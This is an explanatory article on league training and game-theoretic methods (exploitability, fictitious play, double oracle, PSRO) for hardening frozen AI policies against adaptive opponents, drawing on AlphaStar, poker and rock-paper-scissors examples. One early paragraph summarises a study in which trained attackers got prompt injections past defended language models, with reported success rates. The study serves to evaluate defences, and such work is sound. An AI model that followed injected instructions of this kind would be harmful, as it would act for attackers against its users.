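# League training with exploiter agents: hardening a fixed AI policy before deployment

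## Fixed policies, adapting opponents and exploitability

League training prepares an AI system to face opponents by having it play against a growing population of other agents. The population includes saved past versions of the system and exploiters, which are agents whose only task is to beat the system by finding its weaknesses. The AI company DeepMind developed the method for AlphaStar, a program that reached Grandmaster level in the video game StarCraft II in 2019. Researchers have used related methods in poker and Go, and to train language models to withstand manipulation.

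The practical problem behind the method is that opponents can keep learning after a system has stopped. Developers commonly train a system, test it and then freeze its weights (the numbers inside the neural network that determine its behaviour). People who want to beat the system can then play against it for as long as they like, record what worked and, where the weights are public, train an attacker against their own copy.

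Tests before release often leave out opponents who adapt to a fixed policy. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues rated AlphaStar on the game's public matchmaking service under anonymous accounts, so opponents did not know whom they faced. The researchers acknowledged that these conditions do not directly measure how AlphaStar would fare against someone who played it repeatedly and looked for a weakness.

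Leaving out adaptive attackers can reverse the ranking of two defences. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) compares two methods, BCT and ACT, for training language models to ignore prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in text the model will read. On the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B, BCT did better than ACT against a fixed collection of attacks. The researchers then used reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a score) to train a new attacker against each defended model. These attackers succeeded 57.4% of the time against the BCT version and 37.0% against the ACT version. They succeeded almost every time against models with neither defence.

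### Policies, best responses and equilibrium

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose actions based on what it has observed. AlphaStar's policy is a neural network that takes in everything the agent has seen and done since the start of the game and outputs a probability for each possible next action.

The idea of a fixed policy is much older than neural networks. In his first paper on games, in 1928, the mathematician John von Neumann defined a strategy as a complete plan that specifies a decision for every situation that could arise (Kjeldsen 2001, *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem*). This let him treat a whole game, however long, as a single choice in which each player picks a plan without knowing the other's, and the payoffs follow from those plans.

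A frozen policy is a plan in this sense. It may remember earlier moves within a game, search ahead and randomize its actions, but it does not change between games, whatever its opponents have done.

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player gains the other loses. A best response to a fixed opponent is a policy that scores highest against it. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies that are best responses to each other, so neither player gains by changing policy alone. A zero-sum game may have several equilibria, but each player's average payoff is the same in all of them, and this payoff is the value of the game for that player.

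Exploitability measures how far a policy falls short of equilibrium. Write u(π′, π) for the average payoff of an opponent who plays π′ against the policy π, and v for the payoff that this opponent would receive at equilibrium. Then

expl(π) = b(π) − v, where b(π) = the maximum of u(π′, π) over all policies π′.

The first term is what a best-responding opponent earns. The second subtracts what the opponent would earn even against perfect play. The subtraction matters in games where one seat is better than the other. Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017), in *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*, calculated that in the two-player form of Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes, the dealer's seat is worth between 87.7 and 89.7 thousandths of a big blind (the unit of stakes) per hand. A player in the other seat may therefore lose 88 thousandths a hand without making any mistakes.

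Published exploitability figures use different conventions. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) averages the best responder's payoff over the two seats, so the game's value cancels out. *Easy as ABCs* (2024) adds the two payoffs, which doubles the number. Under every convention, zero exploitability means equilibrium.

### A worked example

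Rock-paper-scissors is small enough to work out by hand. A win scores 1, a loss scores -1 and a tie scores 0. The game is symmetric, so its value is zero.

If a policy plays rock 50% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 20%, an opponent who always plays paper wins 50% of games, ties 30% and loses 20%, for an average gain of 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 per game. The table shows the same calculation for each reply and for two other policies.

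| Opponent always plays | Gain against 50/30/20 | Gain against one third each | Gain against always rock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | −0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Paper | +0.3 | 0 | +1 |
| Scissors | −0.2 | 0 | −1 |

An opponent who mixes these replies earns a weighted average of the figures in a column, which cannot exceed the column's largest figure. Exploitability is therefore exactly 0.3 for the 50/30/20 policy and zero for the uniform policy.

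The opponent can find the right reply without seeing the policy, by tallying a few hundred games and finding that rock comes up far more than a third of the time. Playing paper then earns the opponent about 300 points per thousand games for as long as the policy stays fixed. A player who could adapt would notice the run of paper and start playing scissors more often. The uniform policy doesn't need to adapt, because no opponent can gain an average advantage against it.

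### What the minimax theorem guarantees

The uniform policy in rock-paper-scissors is a special case of a general result about games in which one player announces a choice and the other replies. A player who must announce a single action loses to the right reply. Announcing probabilities instead removes this disadvantage, because no reply gains anything on average against a player who chooses each action with probability one third.

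Von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 extends this to every two-player zero-sum game in which each player has finitely many strategies. With p and q for the two players' policies and U(p, q) for the first player's average payoff, the theorem reads

max over p of min over q of U(p, q) = min over q of max over p of U(p, q).

The left side is what the first player can secure when announcing first, and the right side is what the first player receives when the opponent announces first. The two are equal, and this number is the value of the game to the first player.

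Let p* be a policy that attains the maximum on the left. Then p* earns at least the value, on average, against every q, including one designed by somebody with a full copy of p*. The same holds against an opponent who learns, because in each game that opponent plays some policy chosen in light of earlier games, and p* earns at least the value on average against that policy too. The guarantee therefore holds over any number of games. The developer can publish p*, freeze it and leave it running, and no opponent can push its average earnings below the value by studying it.

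This is only a minimum result, and a policy that guarantees it may still miss chances to exploit a weak opponent. Against an opponent who always plays rock, the uniform policy only ties on average, while always playing paper would win every game. The theorem also assumes two players with exactly opposed interests. A later section discusses what happens when this and other conditions fail.

Bowling and colleagues computed a poker policy, Cepheus, that is almost unexploitable. Its exploitability is 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Their benchmark was a person who plays the best possible counter-strategy without error for 200 hands an hour, twelve hours a day, for 70 years. Against a policy with an exploitability of one thousandth of a big blind per hand, that person would still have a 1-in-20 chance of finishing behind.

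The researchers put Cepheus on a website where visitors could play against it and inspect its strategy. Over about 3.56 million hands, Cepheus won roughly 170 thousandths per hand. Most visitors never finished a 100-hand match, so the win rate is weak evidence of how Cepheus would do against skilled, persistent opponents. Assurance against those opponents comes from the exploitability calculation, which covers every possible opponent.

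A program can do better against a particular opponent and still be more exploitable, as Bowling and colleagues also showed by measuring older poker programs. The 2009 version of Hyperborean, the University of Alberta's competition entry, lost slightly less to Cepheus than the 2008 version did (18.9 thousandths per hand compared with 22.5), but its exploitability was much higher, at about 441 compared with 267. Someone choosing between the two versions by these match results would have frozen the more exploitable one.

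### Fixed does not mean deterministic

A fixed policy can be unpredictable, because the agent can make a new random draw from the same probabilities each time it acts. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same situation, and in rock-paper-scissors every such policy has the maximum exploitability of 1. Rudolph and colleagues point out that some learning algorithms can only represent deterministic policies, because they always take the action with the highest estimated value. In chess and Go, an optimal policy need not randomise, because both players see the whole position and move in turn.

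When a policy needs randomness, its opponent must not be able to predict the random draws, and there must be enough of them for the whole game. *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness* (Budinich, 2011) examines a two-action relative of rock-paper-scissors in which equilibrium play requires a fresh coin flip every round. If the players have only enough flips for 90% of the rounds, at least one of them could always gain at least 0.1 per round by switching to another policy.

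Hubáček, Naor and Ullman (2015), in *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?*, proved that in every repeated two-player zero-sum game whose equilibrium needs randomness, the amount needed grows in proportion to the number of rounds. If a policy uses less, an opponent with unlimited computing power can work out the hidden random bits from past play. The policy is then in effect deterministic, and the opponent can best-respond to it.

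In practice, a fixed policy can use a short secret seed to randomize its actions, because real opponents have limited computing power. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the seed can generate a long sequence that no efficient opponent can tell from true randomness. A developer can therefore publish the policy's weights and probabilities, but has to keep the seed secret.

### Why self-play can miss the equilibrium

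The simplest way to train for a two-player game is self-play, in which an agent trains against current copies of itself and each new version learns to beat the one before. In *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) showed that this method assumes a version that beats its predecessor also beats all earlier versions. The assumption holds in a transitive game, where every agent has a single strength rating and the difference in ratings determines the result. It can fail when a game has a cyclic part, and their analysis shows that few games are purely transitive.

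Suppose policy A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A learner that starts at C and always switches to the policy that beats its current one will move to B, then to A, then back to C. A developer who plots each version's win rate against the last will see each one beat its predecessor, but after the full cycle exploitability has not fallen. In rock-paper-scissors, where A is scissors, B is paper and C is rock, it stays at 1 throughout.

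The difficulty remains even when training starts at the uniform policy. Every reply to that policy scores zero, so maximising score alone does not keep a learner there. Smaller training steps do not solve the problem either, because gradient methods in such games generally cycle, diverge or become chaotic.

How often cycling ruins a real training run is less settled. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, states that self-play provably converges to equilibrium in zero-sum games of perfect information but risks cycling in games such as poker. Even in those games, modest changes to self-play may be enough to prevent it. Rudolph and colleagues ran 7,000 training runs on five games with hidden information, all small enough to calculate exploitability exactly. Self-play methods that limit the size of each update and reward the policy for staying random matched or beat algorithms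 designed to avoid cycles. The results show that cycling is a fault of unmodified self-play that a developer can sometimes correct without a league. They do not establish that the rival algorithms are inferior in general, because the comparison covered only one version of most of them and stopped at 10 million steps.

No such exact check is possible for larger games. Cepheus took 900 core-years of computation, even though it plays the smallest variant of poker that people play competitively. AlphaStar chooses among roughly 10²⁶ possible actions at each step, over thousands of steps, and nobody can compute an equilibrium for a game of that size or search through every possible opponent. Developers have to use a sample of opponents instead, and the result depends on which ones the sample contains. If only rock and paper appear in training, paper looks unbeatable. As Balduzzi and colleagues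 write, "It is not enough to beat the agents you know". An exploiter's job in training is to find the missing counter-strategy, in this case scissors, before an outsider does. The following sections examine whether training against such opponents can bring a real policy close enough to equilibrium that it can safely stay frozen while its adversaries go on learning.

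## Fictitious play: training against the average of past opponents

Self-play can cycle because each version learns to beat only the version before it. Fictitious play instead trains each new version against the average of everything its opponent has played so far, so old strategies still count. George Brown set out the idea in *Some Notes on Computation of Games Solutions* (1949), a six-page report for the RAND Corporation, and published the version that researchers usually cite in 1951. For two players, the procedure runs as follows:

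1. In the first round, each player picks any action.
2. Each player counts how often the opponent has used each action, and treats those frequencies as the opponent's policy.
3. Each player picks a best response to that policy, with some rule for choosing between ties.
4. The players add the new actions to the counts and go back to step 2.

If β is the best response in round t + 1, the player's own average changes by

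new average = t/(t + 1) × old average + 1/(t + 1) × β.

The response in round 2 therefore makes up half of the average after that round, and the response in round 100 makes up a hundredth of the average after its round.

Berger (2007) points out in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play* that Brown had the players take turns updating, whereas almost all later work has them update simultaneously. The difference can matter in games that are not zero-sum. If two players are trying to choose the same action but start on different ones, simultaneous updates will make both switch at once, so their actions will still differ. In zero-sum games, both versions converge.

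### Six rounds of rock-paper-scissors

Suppose both players open with rock and break ties in the same way. The game is symmetric, so they make the same moves throughout, and one set of counts describes them both. In the table, they break the first tie, after round 3, by choosing scissors.

| Round | Action | Rock, paper, scissors so far | Best response to the average | Exploitability of the average | Exploitability of the latest action |
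|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | 1, 0, 0 | Paper | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Paper | 1, 1, 0 | Paper | 1/2 | 1 |
| 3 | Paper | 1, 2, 0 | Paper or scissors | 1/3 | 1 |
| 4 | Scissors | 1, 2, 1 | Scissors | 1/4 | 1 |
| 5 | Scissors | 1, 2, 2 | Scissors | 1/5 | 1 |
| 6 | Scissors | 1, 2, 3 | Rock or scissors | 1/6 | 1 |

After round 3, for example, paper would have beaten the one rock and tied the two papers, for a total of 1. Scissors would have beaten the two papers and lost to the rock, also for a total of 1. Dividing by the three rounds gives an exploitability of 1/3.

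If every later tie also goes to the action that has just drawn level, the best total stays at 1 and exploitability after t rounds is 1/t. Exploitability falls more slowly under other tie-breaking rules. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, analyzes the same game with ties broken in favor of rock, then paper, then scissors. The fourth move is then paper, and exploitability rises from 1/3 to 1/2 before falling again. After 900 rounds it is 1/45, compared with 1/900 under the first rule.

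### Robinson's proof

Brown conjectured that the procedure always finds the value of a zero-sum game. Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved this for every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions. As the number of rounds grows, the exploitability of both players' average strategies tends to zero.

For each action, the proof tracks the total payoff that action would have earned against the opponent's past play. The gap between the two players' best totals, divided by the number of rounds, equals the sum of their exploitabilities. Robinson therefore had to show that the gap grows more slowly than the number of rounds, which she did by induction on the size of the game.

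She divided play into blocks of equal length. If some action is never a best response during a block, the players could have played that block in a smaller game without the action. The theorem already holds for the smaller game, so the gap grows very little. If every action is a best response at some point in the block, each one recently had the highest total payoff and can't have fallen far behind since. The gap is then at most a fixed multiple of the block's length, however long play has already lasted. In both cases, the gap becomes negligible when divided by a large enough number of rounds.

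The averages may never settle if the game is not zero-sum. Berger recounts that Lloyd Shapley found an example in which each player has three actions and the players' interests partly align.

### How fast the average improves

Robinson's argument implies only a very slow rate of convergence. If one player has m actions and the other has n, it bounds exploitability after t rounds by a constant times t^(−1/(m+n−2)). With ten actions each, halving this bound takes about 262,000 times as many rounds. In 1959 the mathematician Samuel Karlin conjectured a rate of t^(−1/2) for all games, which would mean that four times as many rounds are always enough to halve the bound.

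*A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (Daskalakis and Pan, 2014) showed that fictitious play can converge as slowly as t^(−1/n) in a game with n actions where one player scores a point if both choose the same action. The proof assumes that ties between equally good actions are broken in whichever way slows convergence most. The paper left open whether the conjecture holds when ties are broken by a fixed rule or do not occur.

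Wang settled that question in 2025 with a ten-action game that has no ties after the first round and in which fictitious play converges at a rate of t^(−1/3). The game combines three copies of rock-paper-scissors. Play stays in one copy for a long time before moving to the next, and the payoffs between copies cancel earlier progress.

In *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026) then proved that the rate can be t^(−1/k) for any whole number k ≥ 2, again without ties after the first move. They checked the proof in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments. Their game for k = 8 has 76 actions per player, and halving its exploitability takes about 256 times as many rounds. Robinson's theorem still guarantees convergence, but no single power of t describes its speed in every game.

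These games were designed to be difficult, and simulations had long appeared to support Karlin's rate, which also holds for some families of games, including generalized versions of rock-paper-scissors. Researchers have also proposed faster variants. In anticipatory fictitious play, listed in *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026), each player also considers the opponent's next move. But in a large game every round requires a full reinforcement-learning run, so developers can run only a few, and they cannot determine from the theory how many are enough.

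The average may also never settle on one equilibrium. *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (2026) gives games with several equilibria where this happens under any tie-breaking rule. A developer who wants a policy to freeze can still safely stop at any sufficiently late round, because exploitability tends to zero.

### Freezing the average

The last two columns of the table show why developers should freeze the average. After six rounds, the average loses at most 1/6 of a point per game, while the latest policy, which always plays scissors, loses every game to an opponent who plays rock. Robinson's guarantee covers only the average, and more training does not help the latest policy because each best response in this example is a single action.

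Rudolph and colleagues explain that, in a game with many moves, averaging past policies means drawing one at random before each game and playing it to the end. A developer can therefore freeze the whole collection of policies and the rule for drawing from it. The system has to make a fresh, secret draw for every game rather than a single draw at release.

A single policy can reproduce the behaviour of a randomly drawn past policy, but its action probabilities in each situation must reflect how often each past policy gets there. Suppose one past policy enters a certain poker situation in 90% of games and always raises there, while another enters it in 10% and always folds. If the developer draws the two equally often, a player who has reached the situation is nine times as likely to be following the first policy. The single policy should therefore raise 90% of the time, not the 50% that a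 simple average of the action probabilities would give.

Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver (2015), in *Fictitious Self-Play in Extensive-Form Games*, built this weighting into a method that works through every state of a game. They compared it with an older method that ignores how often each policy reaches a situation, testing both on Leduc hold'em, a small poker game with a six-card deck. Over 400,000 iterations, the older method gave erratic results, while the weighted one reached a much better approximate equilibrium in all five runs.

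### Fictitious self-play

Working through every state is impractical in large games. In the same paper, Heinrich and colleagues introduced fictitious self-play, which learns from sampled games instead. In each iteration, the agents play games using a mixture of their average policies and latest best responses, and store what happened. Each agent uses reinforcement learning to find an approximate best response to its opponent's average policy, then updates a model of its own average policy from records of its own play.

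The second step works because a game against a fixed opponent is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem, with the opponent as part of the environment. The problem also changes less with each iteration, because each new response carries less weight in the opponent's average, so the agent can start from its previous solution.

Both methods trained for 300 seconds. The exhaustive method, which works through every state, was clearly better in six-card Leduc, but the sampling method learned faster in a 60-card version. In a model of the last betting round of Texas hold'em, with realistic beliefs about the players' cards, the sampling method reduced exploitability (the sum of both players' gains) to 0.11 in 30 seconds. The exhaustive method was still above 0.26 after 300 seconds.

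### Neural fictitious self-play

Fictitious self-play stored its averages as tables of counts. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (Heinrich and Silver, 2016) replaced the tables with neural networks. Each agent has two networks, each with its own memory.

The best-response network estimates how much each action will earn. It is trained by reinforcement learning on a memory of recent play against the other agents, in which new experience overwrites the oldest. It takes the action with the highest estimate, apart from occasional random exploration.

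The average network learns to predict the actions of the agent's own past best responses, rather than to win. It trains on a second memory, which records situations and the actions those responses took in them. Suppose past best responses raised in 70% of the stored visits to a situation and folded in 30%. The network minimises its prediction error by giving raising a probability of 70% and folding 30%, which is the average policy in that situation. Responses that reach the situation more often supply more of the examples, so the weighting described above needs no separate calculation.

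The second memory has to represent all of training evenly. Heinrich and Silver used reservoir sampling, which replaces examples at random so that every example so far has an equal chance of being in the memory. When they kept only recent examples, training diverged.

In the experiments, an agent followed its best-response network in 10% of games and its average network in the rest. Only the best-response games added examples to the second memory, so an agent that always played its average would never produce new best responses to imitate. But its opponents are supposed to learn to beat the average, so they need to face something close to it.

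In Leduc hold'em the method reached an exploitability of 0.06. The researchers compared it with DQN, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that always plays its current best response apart from random exploration. DQN's latest policy and its average behaviour over training were both highly exploitable. A developer therefore has to use the averages as opponents during training, because averaging the saved versions of an ordinary self-play run afterwards does not produce a safe policy.

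Heinrich and Silver also trained agents for limit Texas hold'em and played them against the top three programs from a 2014 competition. The agents lost by 52, 17 and 14 thousandths of a big blind per hand, compared with 750 for a player who always folds. This is strong play for a system that started without any poker knowledge, but the results don't measure how exploitable the agents were. In these matches, the agents always took the average network's most probable action. During training, this version lost about 20 thousandths of a big blind per hand to one of the three programs, while the version that randomized its actions according to the average network lost about 50. As with the two versions of Hyperborean, a better match result need not mean lower exploitability.

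### Where approximation breaks the proof

Robinson's theorem assumes exact best responses and exact averages. A later generalization, which Heinrich and colleagues used, allows errors in both. It replaces Brown's update with

new average = (1 − α) × old average + α × (β + M),

where β may earn up to ε less than a true best response, and M is the error made in averaging. Convergence requires three conditions:

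- the step size α shrinks to zero, but slowly enough that the steps add up to infinity;
- the shortfall ε shrinks to zero;
- the accumulated effect of the averaging errors M also vanishes.

Training a neural network on a limited budget does not guarantee that ε or M will vanish. Heinrich and colleagues left open whether convergence is possible with finite computation per iteration. The limit hold'em agents also did not meet the first condition, because their second memory favoured newer examples, which is roughly equivalent to a constant step size. When Heinrich and Silver tested constant step sizes in the exhaustive method, exploitability levelled off. Random noise in the best responses was less damaging. It slowed learning, but the policies kept improving at every noise level tested.

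A consistent error in the best-response learner is more serious than noise. Suppose the learner in rock-paper-scissors never discovers scissors. After opening with rock, it will play paper in every round, and after 100 rounds its average strategy is 99% paper. The learner can't find a reply that gains more than 0.01 per game, so training appears to have succeeded, even though an opponent who plays scissors would gain 0.98 per game.

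### Recent use in racing and pursuit

Researchers still use fictitious play both on its own and inside larger systems. The AlphaStar league uses a variant called prioritized fictitious self-play to select training opponents. In a 2025 comparison by Rudolph and colleagues, however, neural fictitious self-play did not outperform well-tuned policy-gradient methods.

*DiffFP* (Karthikeyan and Pant, 2025) applies fictitious play to simulated car racing and pursuit games, where actions such as steering vary continuously. Each best response is a diffusion policy, which starts from random noise and refines it step by step into an action. A diffusion policy can give high probability to several distinct choices, such as overtaking on the left or on the right, whereas many standard methods centre their actions on a single choice. DiffFP keeps the past best responses and samples opponents from them with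 the weights that fictitious play prescribes, instead of training a network to imitate the average.

The researchers compared DiffFP with QSM, another method for training policies of this kind, inside the same fictitious-play procedure. Starting behind the race leader, DiffFP closed the gap or overtook in 12 of 20 trials, while QSM did so in 3. With up to five unfamiliar cars on the track, DiffFP crashed in 4 of 20 trials and QSM in 11.

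Two older reinforcement-learning methods appeared to converge to low exploitability in the racing task, yet one often drove in circles and the other frequently left the track. The measurement probably understated their exploitability because it relies on trained best responses. If the attacker drives as badly as the policy it is attacking, it gains little, and a poor policy looks hard to exploit.

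DiffFP's matches were against policies that had trained separately, so none had specialised in beating it. In a game where one agent must work out which landmark its opponents are trying to reach, Karthikeyan and Pant trained a stronger version of that agent by adding two more adversaries to the training population. Even without specialising, this version did 90% better against DiffFP than the version trained by fictitious play alone.

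## Double oracle and PSRO: growing a population by best responses

Fictitious play never discards an old response, so a bad opening policy always keeps some weight in the average. The double oracle algorithm also collects best responses, but it recalculates their weights after every addition, so the weight of a useless policy can drop to zero immediately.

### The double oracle algorithm

McMahan, Gordon and Blum (2003) introduced the double oracle algorithm in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*. Their example is a robot that has to cross a building without being seen. An adversary places sensors after the planner has fixed the robot's policy, much as an attacker would face a frozen system. The robot can't detect the sensors, so it learns nothing about their layout during the run. Both sides do best by randomizing, the robot over routes and the adversary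 over sensor placements.

There are too many routes to list, so the algorithm works with a small part of the game and expands it:

1. Give each player one arbitrary strategy.
2. Fill in a table of payoffs between the strategies found so far, and find an equilibrium of this small game, the meta-game.
3. For each player, search the full game for a best response to the opponent's equilibrium mixture.
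4. If neither response is new, stop. Otherwise add the responses and go back to step 2.

An oracle here is any procedure that returns a best response, and the algorithm uses one for each player. The robot's oracle is an ordinary shortest-path search, because a fixed mixture of sensor placements gives every square of the map a known expected cost.

Each step also shows how far the current solution is from equilibrium. Let a be what the first player's best response earns against the opponent's mixture, and let b be what the first player's mixture earns against the opponent's best response. The value of the game lies between b and a, and the gap a − b is the sum of the two mixtures' exploitabilities. A developer can stop when the gap is small enough. Because the number of strategies is finite, the process must eventually reach a step where neither best response is new. The gap is then zero,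 and the mixtures are an equilibrium of the full game.

On a map of 135 by 113 squares with 92 possible sensor placements, the algorithm finished in 30 steps and 18.3 seconds. A standard solver working on the whole game took 8,713 seconds, partly because the computer ran short of memory. On the smallest problem, the algorithm took 1.9 seconds and the standard solver took 56.8. The algorithm is faster because it never adds some routes to the table, such as those that go in circles.

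### From exact strategies to trained policies

In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) adapted double oracle to games too large for exact search. Their method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), treats whole policies, usually neural networks, as the strategies in the table. It takes the payoffs from simulated games and uses reinforcement learning to train an approximate best response.

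The population starts with one policy that acts at random. In each training game, one player learns while the other uses a saved policy drawn from the current mixture before the game begins. The learner therefore trains against a fixed distribution of opponents, as in fictitious self-play.

PSRO's stopping rule is weaker than double oracle's. An exact search finds no profitable new response only if none exists, but reinforcement learning may also find none because the training failed, as it would for the fictitious-play learner that never discovers scissors.

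### What the meta-game solver changes

The solver is the rule that turns the payoff table into a mixture of opponents for the next policy to train against. Lanctot and colleagues showed that several older methods are PSRO with different solvers:

| Solver's mixture | Resulting method | Behaviour in rock-paper-scissors |
|---|---|---|
| Only the newest saved policy | Iterated best response | Cycles forever |
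| Equal weight on every saved policy | Fictitious play | Approaches the uniform mixture gradually |
| Nash equilibrium of the meta-game | Double oracle | Reaches the uniform mixture once all three actions are present |

Equal weighting ignores how strong each policy is, and training may produce the same response many times. An equilibrium solver can give some policies zero weight, so the next policy does not train against them and may play badly in situations that only they create.

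Lanctot and colleagues tried a compromise that gives every policy a minimum probability. With K saved policies and one in training, each gets at least γ/(K + 1). When they ran a parallel version of PSRO on Leduc hold'em, γ = 0.4 brought play closest to equilibrium, while γ = 0.1 won the most from a fixed opponent.

The developer can use one mixture of policies to choose training opponents and freeze a different one. A solver can give weak policies some weight so that the next learner practises against them, and the developer can leave those policies out of the final system.

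### Rock-paper-scissors from a population of rock

The table shows double oracle starting from a population that contains only rock. The last two columns give the mixtures that Anytime PSRO, a later method, would choose from the same populations.

| Population | Double oracle's mixture | Exploitability | Anytime mixture | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Always rock | 1 | Always rock | 1 |
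| Rock, paper | Always paper | 1 | 1/3 rock, 2/3 paper | 1/3 |
| Rock, paper, scissors | One third each | 0 | One third each | 0 |

If the population starts with only rock, the best response is paper. Paper beats rock, so the equilibrium of the two-strategy meta-game is to play paper every time. The best response to paper is scissors, and once scissors joins the population, the equilibrium is to play each of the three strategies with equal probability.

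Exploitability stays at 1 until the last step. A developer who ran out of budget with only rock and paper in the population would freeze paper, which is unbeaten there, and any opponent who played scissors would then win every game. Fictitious play does better at the same stage, because its average after two rounds is half rock and half paper, which has an exploitability of 1/2.

More training can also make the solution worse. *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three strategies. The second strategy beats the first by 1 point, the third beats the second by 2, and the first and third tie. Double oracle starts with the first strategy, whose exploitability is 1. It then adds the second and puts all the weight on it, which raises exploitability to 2. In a nine-strategy version of this game, exploitability rises at every step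 except the last.

### Choosing a mixture that can be frozen early

In double oracle, the meta-game restricts both players to strategies already in the population, but a real opponent can play any strategy. Anytime PSRO therefore chooses the mixture of saved policies that loses least to the best opponent in the full game.

In the population of rock and paper, let x be the probability of playing rock. An opponent gains x per game by playing paper and (1 − x) − x = 1 − 2x by playing scissors. The larger of these gains is smallest when they are equal, at x = 1/3. No opponent can then gain more than 1/3 per game, even though the population has no scissors policy yet. In the three-strategy example, minimizing the opponent's largest gain means playing the first strategy two thirds of the time and the second one third, which reduces exploitability to 2/3 instead of raising it to 2.

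If the calculations are exact, exploitability under this rule never rises from one step to the next, because every mixture available before an addition is still available afterwards. The developer can stop at any step and freeze the least exploitable mixture the population allows.

The exact method needs each best response to be new. Against a mix of one third rock and two thirds paper, both paper and scissors gain 1/3. If the oracle returns paper, which is already in the population, the population does not change and exploitability stays at 1/3. McAleer and colleagues acknowledge that new best responses may be hard to find with reinforcement learning. They suggest rewarding the learner for being different, an idea covered in the section on training exploiters.

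Searching the full game exactly is impossible in large games, so Anytime PSRO trains one opponent by reinforcement learning while adjusting the mixture against it. Whenever the opponent finds a weakness, the mixture shifts weight towards policies that do better against that opponent. At the end of the step, the opponent joins the population. An undertrained opponent can miss weaknesses, so the guarantee no longer holds exactly.

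In McAleer and colleagues' experiments, Anytime PSRO's exploitability still tended not to rise. In a game where players choose points on a continuous landscape, ordinary PSRO repeatedly became more exploitable and took about 5 million games to return to the exploitability of its random starting policy. Anytime PSRO was less exploitable than PSRO throughout this experiment.

### How many steps may be necessary

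Each step of PSRO requires a full reinforcement-learning run for each player, followed by games to fill in the table. If two players have K policies each, adding one policy to each side creates 2K + 1 new pairings. For Leduc hold'em, McAleer and colleagues played 3,000 games per pairing. With n players the table has Kⁿ entries, so Lanctot and colleagues designed a parallel version that doesn't need it. This version trains a fixed number of policies at once against slightly outdated copies of one another, which saves time and storage but is less exact.

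Zhang and Sandholm (2024), in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, proved that the number of steps double oracle takes can grow exponentially with the size of the game's description. Their construction builds on a game in which each player names a number and the bigger number wins. If players write the number in binary, one digit at a time, they can choose among 2ᵏ numbers in a game with about k situations.

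Suppose the population starts with 0. Any larger number is a best response, and in the worst case the oracle returns 1. The meta-game solution then puts all its weight on 1, the oracle returns 2, and the largest number in the population keeps rising by one per step. With 20 digits, the algorithm needs about a million training runs to reach the top. An oracle that returned the largest number would finish almost immediately, so the number of runs depends on how the algorithm breaks ties. Zhang and Sandholm state the tie-breaking assumptions behind each of their bounds.

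Stopping early in this game leaves no protection, since exploitability stays at its maximum until the largest number enters the population. The Anytime rule does not help, because a number larger than everything in the population beats every mixture of its members.

*Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves that for any solver that uses only the payoff table, and any number N, there is a game with N strategies in which PSRO either never reaches equilibrium or has to add all N. Some of these games have an equilibrium that uses only a few strategies, and a different solver could find it in a few steps. But that solver would need information about strategies not yet in the table.

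These are all worst cases. McAleer and colleagues point out that in many games double oracle stops well before it has added every strategy. But a developer who can run only 50 steps cannot tell from the payoff table whether the game is one of them.

### Choosing better additions

Global PSRO, which Zhang, Yang and colleagues propose, tests several possible additions to the population before choosing one. It trains responses to a range of mixtures, including the one from an ordinary solver and others drawn at random. For each response, it estimates how exploitable the best mixture would be if that response joined the population. It then adds the response with the lowest estimate, along with the attacker it trained to make that estimate. A single network that takes the mixture as an input represents all the candidate responses, so the method doesn't have to train each one from scratch.

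Every method used the same number of steps of simulated play, including those used to test candidates. In 13-card Goofspiel, a bidding game, Global PSRO's best population mixture had an estimated exploitability of 0.046 after 153.6 million steps. The figure was 0.193 for PSRO with an equilibrium solver, 0.191 for Anytime PSRO and 0.132 for the best of the other methods. Choosing among the same candidates at random removed much of the benefit. In Kuhn poker, a much smaller game, PSRO with an equilibrium solver did about as well as Global PSRO or slightly better.

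These Goofspiel figures come from trained attackers because an exact calculation required too much computation, so the true exploitability may be higher. They are also for the best mixture the population could support, which a developer still has to find before freezing it.

*Self-Play PSRO* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2022) deals with games whose equilibrium mixes many actions. The paper uses a six-action variant of rock-paper-scissors in which equilibrium play gives every action the same probability. A method that adds only deterministic responses must add all six before it can represent this equilibrium, whereas a single randomized policy could represent it. Self-Play PSRO therefore trains an extra policy against the opponent's current best response and adds that policy's average over training to the population. In Leduc hold'em, its exploitability was much lower than that of PSRO or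 Anytime PSRO from the first step onwards.

### Making each response cheaper

Training every new response from scratch wastes what earlier ones have learned. Fusion-PSRO, by Lian (2024), starts the next network from an average of existing networks' parameters, weighted toward networks with a higher probability in the meta-game equilibrium. In Leduc hold'em and Liar's Dice, this lowered the exploitability of nearly every version of PSRO that Lian tested. Averaging parameters approximates combining the policies only when the networks are similar.

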